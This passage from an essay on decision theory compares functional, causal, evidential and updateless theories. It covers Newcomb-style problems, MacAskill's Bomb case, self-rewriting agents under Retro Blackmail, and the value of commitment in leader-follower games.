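Write D(x) for the output of the agent's decision procedure after she observes x. An FDT agent picks the act a with the highest value of

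Σ P(o | do(D(x) = a)) × U(o).

The formula for CDT had P(o | x, do(a)) in this place. Here the agent sets the output of a procedure instead of a physical act. She also no longer conditions the probabilities on x, which only identifies the output she is setting.

Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect of this with the transparent boxes. An agent who sees a full box sets D(full). If she sets it to "one box", the box is full with probability 0.99. It is empty with probability 0.01, and then D(empty) determines what she does. If D(empty) is "both", her expected payoff is 990,010, as in the top row of the table. If D(full) is also "both", her expected payoff is 11,000. So when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which the box she is looking at is probably empty. She thinks that if her procedure gave a different answer, the predictor's forecast would have been different too, but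 she doesn't think her act changes the past.

This form of the rule sets one output at a time, as Dai's first version did. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form that compares whole policies, which they say matters in some problems with several agents. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the theory in a philosophy journal.

The main weakness of functional decision theory is that nobody has a general account of subjunctive dependence. If a procedure returns "one box" on some input, it does so by logical necessity. Asking what would happen if it returned "both" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason well enough about conjectures that may be false. They take the dependencies as given, and call discovering them from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem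 for the theory.

### Two separate questions

FDT differs from CDT in two ways that people often conflate. The first is whether an agent conditions on what she has observed. The second is how she works out what would follow from her choice. She can treat the choice as evidence, trace only its physical effects, or trace its logical consequences as well.

| | Evidential | Causal | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
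| Conditions on observations | EDT | CDT | Updateful FDT |
| Does not condition on them | Updateless EDT; cohesive decision theory, evidential version | Updateless CDT; cohesive decision theory, causal version | FDT; Wei Dai's UDT |

UDT's place in this table is debatable. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended it to be evidential, but they group it with FDT because the two theories seem to rely on the same kind of dependence. They know of no earlier work on updateful FDT.

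The smoking lesion case distinguishes EDT from CDT and FDT. A lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke because the lesion is not affected by whether they smoke and does not predict their choice by computing it. One defect of the case is that if everyone in a population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case in their argument but recommend that philosophers abandon it.

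### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues make the separation exact with a diagram called a mechanised graph. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's policy. One arrow runs from the policy to the act, and another runs to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases his forecast on what kind of agent she is.

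Each theory is then an operation on this graph:

- A follower of EDT conditions on the act. The act is evidence about the policy, which is evidence about the prediction, so one box looks better.
- A follower of CDT sets the act and cuts the arrow that leads into it from the policy. The act now carries no information about the prediction, so two boxes look better.
- A follower of FDT sets the policy. The change runs forward to the act and to the prediction, so one box looks better.

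When the boxes are transparent, the agent sees what the predictor did, so the graph has one more arrow, from the prediction to the act. A follower of EDT conditions on the prediction too, which blocks the path that made her act evidence about it, so she takes both boxes. A follower of FDT doesn't condition on the prediction, so the path stays open for her.

An updateless follower of CDT also takes one box in this case. She chooses a policy without conditioning on what she sees, and she uses the same graph as FDT because the prediction is a physical effect of her policy. Logical dependence therefore makes no difference to the choice here. To take one box, though, an agent needs both to choose among policies and to avoid conditioning on what she sees. If she chose among policies but still conditioned on seeing the million, the box would be full under every policy and she would take both.

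The causal reading of the updateless rule has a weakness that this graph does not show. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice from her genes. No commitment she could make after birth affects his forecast, so even ex ante a causal reasoner would plan to take both boxes, unless she imagines choosing her own genes. An evidential version of the rule does not depend in this way on when the planning happens.

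The theories also differ in what an agent has to know. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a follower of EDT could learn what she needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. A follower of CDT needs an experiment that randomly assigns acts, and an updateless follower of CDT needs one that randomly assigns policies. Nobody can yet describe a suitable experiment for FDT. They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only observation and seems to disagree with FDT only in cases like the smoking lesion.

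### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In one well-known case, an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself in another room. Logical dependence matters in this case, but updatelessness does not. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, each gets 1,000,000 if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that her act has no effect on her copy and that she gains 1,000 by defecting whatever the copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1,000 each. Followers of EDT cooperate because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. Followers of FDT cooperate because both players are running the same procedure, which will give the same answer in both rooms.

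Neither player observes anything before choosing, so a policy is just an act, and the prior is the same as the agent's current probabilities. Giving up updating therefore changes nothing. In the graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw for a causal reasoner, the two players' policies have a common cause, their shared source code, but neither policy affects the other, so an updateless follower of CDT still defects. MacDermott and colleagues give the following verdicts for all six theories.

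| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Newcomb's original problem is a poor test of updatelessness because EDT already leads to one-boxing there. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) make a related point in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They think EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem does not show it, since cohesive decision theory and FDT also lead to one-boxing.

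The same holds for any game in which the players choose once and see nothing first. If Ann follows FDT and plays simultaneous Chicken against her copy, she compares both yielding (−0.5 each) with both daring (−10 each), and she yields. Her threat to dare whatever Ben does is different because she sees Ben's move before she acts. She carries out the threat only if she doesn't let what she sees change her policy.

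### A causal reasoner who may be inside the prediction

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a follower of CDT could reach the ex ante optimal policy without giving up CDT. Their approach changes what she believes about where she is. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor makes his forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent. She can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. If she is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real box. If she is real, taking one box costs her 1,000. With equal credence in the two possibilities, one box is better by

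0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT who thinks she may be the predictor's simulation takes one box for purely causal reasons. She thinks she controls either the act or the prediction, depending on whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Under FDT, the agent treats her choice as settling both.

The same reasoning works in counterfactual mugging if the predictor needs to simulate the agent only when the coin lands heads. An agent asked for 100 is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or a simulation run after heads. If she cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 to her, the same as before the toss.

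When the predictor is less accurate, the agent has to decide how much credence to give to being simulated. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent therefore makes one decision on heads and two on tails, one simulated and one real. "Halfers" keep the probability of each side of the coin at 1/2, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal credence to each of the three decisions, so theirs is 1/3.

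Thirders and halfers make the same choice when the prize is a million, but not when it is 2,500. Calculated from the prior, taking one box is then worth 1,875 and taking both is worth 1,625. A thirder finds that one box is better by 2,500/3 − 2,000/3, or about 167, while a halfer finds that it is worse by 125 and takes both. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that CDT always permits an agent who reasons as a thirder to follow the ex ante optimal policy, provided that only the behaviour of her exact copies depends on hers.

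Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and opponents who merely resemble the agent. They model the resemblance as a function from the probabilities of her acts to the probabilities of the other party's acts. Their main result applies when this function is differentiable, meaning roughly that a small change in her policy has a proportionally small effect on the other party. They can then construct beliefs about where she is under which the ex ante optimal policy is stable for a follower of CDT. A policy is stable if, once she expects to follow it, no other act looks better to her.

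Other policies may be stable too. The test is whether a slight shift towards some act would raise the ex ante value of the policy, and bad policies can pass it. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice with no memory of the first time, and who counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Theodora tends to act as Dorothea does, but less decisively. Three policies are stable for Dorothea:

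| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.19 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 2.08 |

The best available policy is at 0.88 and the worst is at 0.36. CDT does not determine which of them she should settle on.

The result also requires that the agent can randomize and that each party that depends on her randomizes afresh every time it acts. She may also have to take seriously the possibility that she is someone with different observations. If the twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours, an agent who sees her own shoes and concludes that she can't be the other twin will defect. If nobody runs a simulation, she still has to identify with the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable if she believes that the prediction will match her act exactly.

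The approach can fail altogether if the other party's behaviour can change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable beliefs about where she is would lead a follower of CDT to the ex ante optimal policy. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if they give some credence to her being any exact copy of her that might exist, and none to her being in a situation that cannot arise. Opponents in games often do change their behaviour abruptly. When Ben moves first in Chicken, he gets −1 if he yields, because Ann will then dare. If he dares and she answers by daring with probability p, he expects −10 × p. His best move switches from daring to yielding as p rises past 0.1, so the guarantee for smooth dependence does not cover Ann's threat if Ben calculates exactly.

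## Whether it is rational to act as one would have committed to act

An agent who follows updateless or functional decision theory pays at the cash machine, but that alone does not make paying rational. The usual argument that it is rational goes like this:

1. Beforehand, the agent would prefer to be bound to a policy.
2. A rational agent should not need outside help to get what it can get by choosing.
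3. So it should now do what that policy says.

### Wanting to be bound

Premise 1 is plainly true of the traveller in the desert but, as Yudkowsky and Soares show, not of every agent whose act is correlated with good results. A follower of CDT would bind herself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion case, however, she would turn down an offer to bind her not to smoke, because being bound would not improve her chance of survival.

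The premise is less secure when the agent hears about the problem too late. In counterfactual mugging, she learns of the bet only after the coin has landed, so she never wanted to be bound, though she would have if she had known earlier. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, defends "inceptive maximization", which means following the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning instead of taking the act that has the highest now. What such a rule recommends depends on when the beginning was. The agent pays if it was before the toss, but keeps her 100 if it was when she heard about the coin.

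A follower of CDT who faces a predictor that reads her genes sees no point in binding herself at any age, because no moment in her life is early enough to causally affect the prediction. Premise 1 is therefore false for her.

### The options one has now

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) offers some support for premise 2. An agent who chooses among policies can do anything an updateful agent can do, because she can pick the policy of acting as if she had updated, but an updateful agent cannot always follow the best policy. Choosing among policies is therefore never worse, judged by the prior, and is sometimes better.

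The standard reply is that a person chooses among the options she has at the time. In the desert, the traveller can sign a contract but cannot yet hand over the money. By the time she is in town and can hand it over or keep it, the driver has already rescued her. She can never bring about her rescue by choosing to pay, so premise 2 does not apply to her.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes this reply about a case of blackmail. Someone can escape ruin by paying 1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay, and will never face such a situation again. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers in *On Functional Decision Theory* that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He calls the refusal insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement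 from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar difficulty. If the agent is a deterministic machine, she can take only one act, yet a follower of CDT still compares several. They conclude that someone who denies that an agent controls the output of her procedure should also deny that she controls her own act. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that a follower of CDT who considers taking one box imagines a perfectly possible world in which her procedure has that output. Also, even if the agent is deterministic, the worlds that a follower of CDT compares all agree with what she has already seen, while those that a follower of FDT compares may not.

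The traveller might instead bind herself internally, without a contract. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that an ideally rational agent could do this. But he thinks that when the time came, she would blindly carry out the plan and would no longer be deciding anything. If he is right, a rational agent may end up paying even though it is never rational to choose to pay, and the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

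*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) says more bluntly that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are good to have. A reader objected that this wins the argument by definition. The objection is fair, since the dispute is over whether a decision can be wise because it belongs to the best policy.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box costs $100. The Left box is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note with its prediction that she would take Right. The agent is the last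 person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor.

Let L be the loss from burning to death, in the same units as the 100. An agent who sees no bomb takes Left, so the only question is what she does if she sees one.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor errs | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, no cost | Death | −L / 10²⁴ |
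| Take Right | Bomb in Left, pays 100 | No bomb, no cost | About −100 |

Left is the better policy under the prior probabilities unless death is worse than losing 10²⁶. A follower of FDT therefore takes Left, even though they can see the bomb there. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the 100 instead.

MacAskill thinks that acting as one would have committed to act breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. The principle is that when an agent is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act, she should take the act with the best outcome, which she can do without a theory of expected utility.

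Abram Demski, who researches updateless theories, replied that nobody should state a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. The situation in Bomb is a rare outcome of a process in which the predictor is almost always right, and Demski would judge an agent by how she does over the whole process. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and the rest save $100 each. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT on Bomb, arguing that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, so if the agent decides to take Left, the predictor almost certainly forecast that she would.

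MacAskill anticipated the appeal to the prior and objected to it with an example. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He says that, by her prior, she should still choose avocado. The objection fails because the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, which is hummus. An updateless agent ignores what she has learned only where responding to it would have made her worse off in some other situation.

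Another comment on MacAskill's essay notes that the story does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she took it, and the predictor should have left the bomb out. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that something went wrong, whatever her policy for bombs, so an updateless agent takes Right. The case is a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

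The remaining disagreement is about whether outcomes the agent has already ruled out should still count, as Demski holds and MacAskill denies. Anyone who says the traveller should pay because paying was best by the prior must also endorse taking Left in Bomb. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay but the agent in Bomb should save her life needs another reason for paying. Gauthier's 1994 test supplies one, since the traveller who pays is better off than if she had made no commitment, while the agent who burns is worse off.

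MacAskill's other objections concern FDT's distinction between a prediction and a mere correlation. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and that the English tend to take both. This predictor does not run anything like the agent's procedure, so a follower of FDT should apparently take both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. A series of cases could also lead by tiny steps from a lesion to a full simulation, and at some point in the series a trivial physical change would reverse what the agent ought to do under FDT.

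He also doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical system runs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". These are serious difficulties for FDT, but they do not affect the three-step argument, because updateless EDT and cohesive decision theory do not use FDT's notion of dependence.

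### A theory of commitment instead of a theory of choice

MacAskill suspects that FDT does not compete with CDT and EDT. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging acts, from a decision procedure, which is the method someone uses to decide. In chess the criterion is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on. He reads CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness, and much of the argument for FDT as support for a decision procedure. He suggests "global" CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules alike by their causal effects. On this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what she is like.

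Some sympathizers of FDT have similarly proposed treating it as a theory of commitment. CDT or EDT would still determine which choices are rational, while FDT would determine which commitments are good to have made. A person would make one general commitment, as early as possible, to act as FDT recommends. If she later faces the bomb, she takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. She need not think that Left is the rational choice or that she can change the past.

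This makes FDT's recommendations easier to understand and explains why the two sides so often misunderstand each other, but it does not explain why the agent should keep the commitment. If the traveller can still break it at the cash machine, her theory of rational choice recommends doing so, and a driver who predicts well will foresee this. If she cannot break it, she has turned herself into Schwarz's automaton, and whether people can do that by an act of will is a question for psychology. MacIntosh's reversion problem is the same difficulty for dispositions.

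The proposal also leaves open what the commitment covers. Someone who makes it today could include predictions that others made yesterday, but a causal reasoner has no reason to include them, since nothing she does now can affect them. To work out which commitments would have been good, she still has to know what would have followed from each one, and causal, evidential and logical versions of the theory disagree about that.

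Global CDT also has trouble with timing. If an agent evaluates her dispositions only after the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed tails, the disposition to pay just costs her 100.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

Defenders of one-boxing have long asked why two-boxers end up with so little money if two-boxing is rational. Greene develops this objection into a general theory, on which a decision is rational if decisions of that kind reliably produce what the agent values, given what she believes. He thinks philosophers go wrong by starting from axioms that feel obvious, such as that only the present matters when one decides, and looking at the results afterwards.

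Schwarz answers that it depends on how one measures success. With two transparent boxes, an agent gets 1,000 more by taking both, whether they see the million or an empty box. Followers of CDT therefore always do better than one-boxers who see the same thing, but one-boxers do far better on average across everyone who enters the room, because they see the million far more often. Schwarz accepts comparing these averages as a sensible test for an engineer building an agent, but not as a test of which choice is right.

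He adds that an engineer has other ways to get the same results. Under CDT, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail, and an agent who cares about her copy will cooperate with it. This resembles MacIntosh's proposal, except that the agent has these desires from the start.

Even by the engineer's test, no theory is best everywhere, because every theory does badly in some environment. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a mind reader could give a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT. They therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever the reason.

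They admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose that a game punishes everyone who does the same thing as a copy of one particular follower of FDT. The payoffs depend only on acts, yet that agent always loses and other agents may win. Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition exists. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. A follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in a box, which the agent cannot affect.

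Schwarz describes a mirror image of Newcomb's problem called Newcomb's Revenge. The predictor fills the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so those who would take one box in the original get 1,000 and those who would take both get 1,001,000. If the predictors never err and an agent will face exactly one of the two problems, being a one-boxer is better only when the chance of facing the original is above about 50.03%.

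Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in another problem. But an updateless agent can cope with it. If she thinks it likely enough beforehand, her best policy is to take both boxes in the original problem too, and she follows that policy. She cannot cope with a predictor who punishes her way of deciding, whatever acts it leads to, but no other agent can cope with a predictor who punishes theirs either. A reader of Schwarz's essay suggested that the original problem is more common in life than Newcomb's Revenge, since people often reward a trustworthy character and seldom punish one. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so their choices may not be Newcomb problems.

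### Measuring performance

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, replaces talk of "winning" with an explicit measure. A theory's performance is the average utility that would result if a policymaker, through education or regulation, got a whole population to follow it. He proves that CDT performs at least as well as EDT if everyone has accurate beliefs and a theory affects people only through the acts it leads to.

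In Newcomb's problem a theory may also affect people through the prediction. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction rises when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Followers of CDT always collect x, but they find z less often. Their average gain over followers of EDT is

x − z × Δ,

so CDT performs better exactly when Δ is below x/z. With the usual sums that is 0.001.

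If the predictor reads eye movements or brain activity that a person's theory influences, Δ may be close to 1, and EDT performs better. If the predictor uses age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT performs better by 1,000, however accurate the predictions were before the policymaker intervened. Sjölander assumes that theories leading to the same act lead to the same predictions, so the result for EDT also applies to FDT and any other theory that always leads to one-boxing. A defender of CDT can accept all of this and reply that it shows what a policymaker should teach, but not what a person in front of the boxes should take.

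Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends two-boxing by describing cases that could actually happen. The predictor does not have to be nearly perfect, since with the usual sums CDT and EDT conflict at any accuracy above 50.05%. In Neal's set-up, participants first spend a short time in an examination room, where the predictor may measure things like their height, weight and head size. The predictor may also know their age, school grades and birthplace. Once the boxes are filled, each participant can think for as long as she likes, with pencil and paper. Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly right when one pictures the problem this way. To strengthen the intuition, he constructs a simpler "impersonal" version. He thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and the decision whether to vote in a large election resemble this version more closely than they resemble Newcomb's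 problem.

However, Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, so that she could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. CDT then favours taking one box, for the reason Cooper and colleagues gave. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, she may do best to choose at random. Neal concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in every version.

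His realistic cases are a good test of EDT but a weak test of commitment, because binding oneself on the way to the examination does not change one's birthplace or school grades. Where the predictor relies on such facts, premise 1 is false and the argument for acting as if committed fails. The driver in the desert, however, responds to what the traveller will do, which a contract would change.

Greene predicts that, given enough time and variety, people will move towards norms that make them more successful. Training can push a model in the opposite direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely, to train the language model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if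 both defected, while a lone defector gained 2 and the other copy lost 1. The experimenters scored each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Against any given mix of answers, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, so the training favoured defection even though universal cooperation would have scored higher. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On a test of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The experimenters chose a simplified setting that would make the effect easy to observe, and they don't have a good estimate of how large it is in ordinary training.

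### Whether an agent would keep its own theory

Only naive followers of CDT are dynamically inconsistent, in the sense that they make plans and then drop them. A sophisticated follower carries out every plan she makes. Yet before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, she would turn herself into an agent who pays, if she could. Richard Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if an agent who uses it to choose a decision theory may choose that same theory, an idea that Brian Skyrms discussed in 1982 and Meacham took up in his paper on binding. CDT is not self-recommending for an agent who expects to meet a good predictor, even if she carries out all her plans.

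How much this counts against CDT is unclear, because other theories can also fail to recommend themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, a follower of FDT would never want to switch in a fair problem. But in one of MacAskill's examples, people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and a follower would switch if she could. The argument from self-recommendation therefore needs the same missing definition of fairness as the argument from success.

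Soares and Fallenstein show that a follower of CDT who can rewrite her own procedure would not turn into a follower of FDT. Suppose a machine running CDT will soon be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each and mutual defection is worth 1. Before the copying, the machine rewrites itself to cooperate, because this causes both copies to cooperate. If it misses that chance and gets another one after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged, because it now regards the other copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same at both times, but after the copying it can no longer cause the other copy to cooperate.

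A machine that follows causal decision theory and rewrites itself at time t becomes one that always does what it would have been best to commit to at t, judged by the effects of committing then. The new machine does well against predictors who examine it after t, but no better than the old one against predictors whose information dates from before t.

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem exploits this weakness. A researcher has stolen the machine's original source code and may release a virus that would cost the researcher and the machine 150 million each unless the machine pays 100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the machine will pay. After the theft but before the researcher decides, the machine can rewrite itself to refuse.

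Refusing would be the better policy, because the researcher would work out from the original code that the machine was going to rewrite itself to refuse, and would not release the virus. But a machine that reasons causally treats the forecast as depending on the stolen code, not on anything it does now. If the researcher has predicted that it will refuse, it has no need to rewrite itself. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. So the machine does not rewrite itself, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the machine pays. Depending on how it models the situation, it might even spend 49 million to stop someone else from making the change.

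The successor fails in the same way, even if the machine creates it before the theft. The researcher bases the forecast on the machine's original code, so causal reasoning treats that forecast as independent of anything the machine does. Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing among whole policies does not help an agent that evaluates them causally. The agent also has to treat the researcher's forecast as depending on its own decision. This hardly matters for humans, since nobody has a detailed model of a person's mind from before she first thought about commitments. It could matter for a program if someone else has its early code.

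## What an agent gains when others can predict its commitment

Game theorists use leader-follower games to measure what a commitment is worth. These are also called Stackelberg games, after the economist who used them in 1934 to study two competing firms. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower learns it and gives his best response. He may learn it by watching her sign a contract or by predicting her. An agent is therefore in the leader's position if others can predict her policy and she will carry it out, even if she acts last, as the traveller does at the cash machine.

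Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a small game that shows the effect.

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time and neither can predict the other, the leader plays Up, which gives her 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. He works this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. If she can commit to Down, his best response is Right, and she gets 2. Just announcing Down would not be credible, because she would still get 1 more by playing Up.

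For the leader, this game is a small version of Newcomb's problem. Playing Up adds 1 to her payoff, like taking the transparent box, and the follower's playing Right adds 2, like a full opaque box. The follower acts as the predictor and has a reason to predict correctly, since he earns 1 if he plays Left when she plays Up or Right when she plays Down. Against an accurate predictor, a leader who uses CDT plays Up and gets 1, while a leader who uses EDT or FDT plays Down and gets 2.

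### Committing to a mixture

The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, which leaves her act to chance with fixed probabilities. Suppose she commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right now earns the follower 0.51 on average and Left earns him 0.49, so he plays Right. Her expected payoff is

0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

As she moves the probability of Up closer to one half, her payoff approaches 2.5.

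This works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If he can also foresee the outcome, he responds to the act itself, and she gets at most 2, less than if he could predict only the probabilities.

Being predictable can hurt an agent, as in Matching Pennies. Two players each show a coin. The leader wins 1 from the follower if both coins show the same side and loses 1 to him if they don't. When they choose simultaneously, each shows heads half the time and breaks even on average. If the leader commits to heads, or if the follower can predict that she will show heads without a commitment, he shows tails and she loses 1 every time. If she commits to tossing the coin fairly, she breaks even on average whatever he does. To avoid this loss, an agent whose policy others can read needs a source of randomness that they can't predict.

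Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who may commit to any mixed strategy never has to accept such a loss, because her best commitment gives her at least as much as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The result requires a two-player game in which the leader cannot back out and the follower knows her mixed strategy and responds optimally. When two responses are equally good for the follower, either he must pick the one that suits the leader, or she must be able to break the tie by adjusting her probabilities slightly.

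Suppose a leader commits to her part in the equilibrium that is best for her, which may be a mix of several acts. Every act the follower might have played in that equilibrium is still a best response for him. At least one of those acts gives her no less than her equilibrium payoff, because that payoff is an average over them. She therefore does at least as well as in that equilibrium if he breaks ties in her favour. Conitzer notes that if he breaks ties against her, her payoff could fall anywhere in an interval, but that interval is still more favourable to her than the range of her equilibrium payoffs. If she can commit only to a single act, the best one may leave her better or worse off than an equilibrium would, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*.

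The condition about ties matters in Conitzer's game. If the leader plays Up exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent, and she gets 2.5 if he plays Right but only 0.5 if he plays Left. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, showed that such ties are normal when the best commitment is a mixture. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique best commitment. It is either a single act, to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixture to which he has another best response that leaves her worse off.

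Moving away from the tie gives the leader some protection but lowers the most she can expect to get. Let u be the probability that she plays Up, with u below one half. She gets 2 + u if the follower correctly plays Right, and only u if he plays Left by mistake. He loses 1 − 2u by making that mistake. At u = 0.49 he loses only 0.02 while she loses 2, so even a slightly careless follower could ruin her plan. At u = 0.4 she can expect no more than 2.4, but he now loses 0.2 by playing Left. A leader who doubts that others predict or calculate exactly therefore has a reason to choose a lower u and give up some of the possible gain.

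### Commitments that respond to the other side

A policy can also depend on what the other player does. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) gives an example in which such a policy achieves what no commitment to a single act can.

| Row player's payoff, column player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left is always better for the column player, so without commitments the row player chooses Top and each gets 2. Suppose the column player commits first to playing Right after Top and Left after Bottom. The row player now gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so he chooses Bottom, and the column player gets 3. Harrenstein and colleagues call this an extortion and see it as a promise combined with a threat.

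They also proved that in a two-player game with conditional commitments of this kind, a player never does worse by committing first than by committing second. This holds even for Matching Pennies, where the leader can commit to showing whatever the follower shows. With three players, committing first can leave a player worse off. In their example, two allies have identical preferences and the third player wants a different outcome. If one ally commits first, the third player can force her favourite outcome, and the allies get 1 each. If that ally instead commits last and his partner commits first, the allies get 2 each.

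*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) studies absolute commitments, which are irrevocable and can depend on the content of other agents' commitments. Its main example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that its creator can no longer control and that others can usually read.

In a simple game, one player can hand over a coin or keep it, and the other can then start a nuclear war that would be ruinous for both. By backward induction, he keeps the coin because she would never start the war. If she can first commit to starting the war unless she gets the coin, he hands it over.

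Which side gives way can depend on which commits first. British prime ministers write secret letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. If an enemy knew the letter ordered retaliation, it might not attack. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already committed to attacking if the letter orders retaliation. The prime minister must then choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country without a deterrent. If Britain had committed first, it could have threatened a pre-emptive attack on any enemy that did not renounce retaliation.

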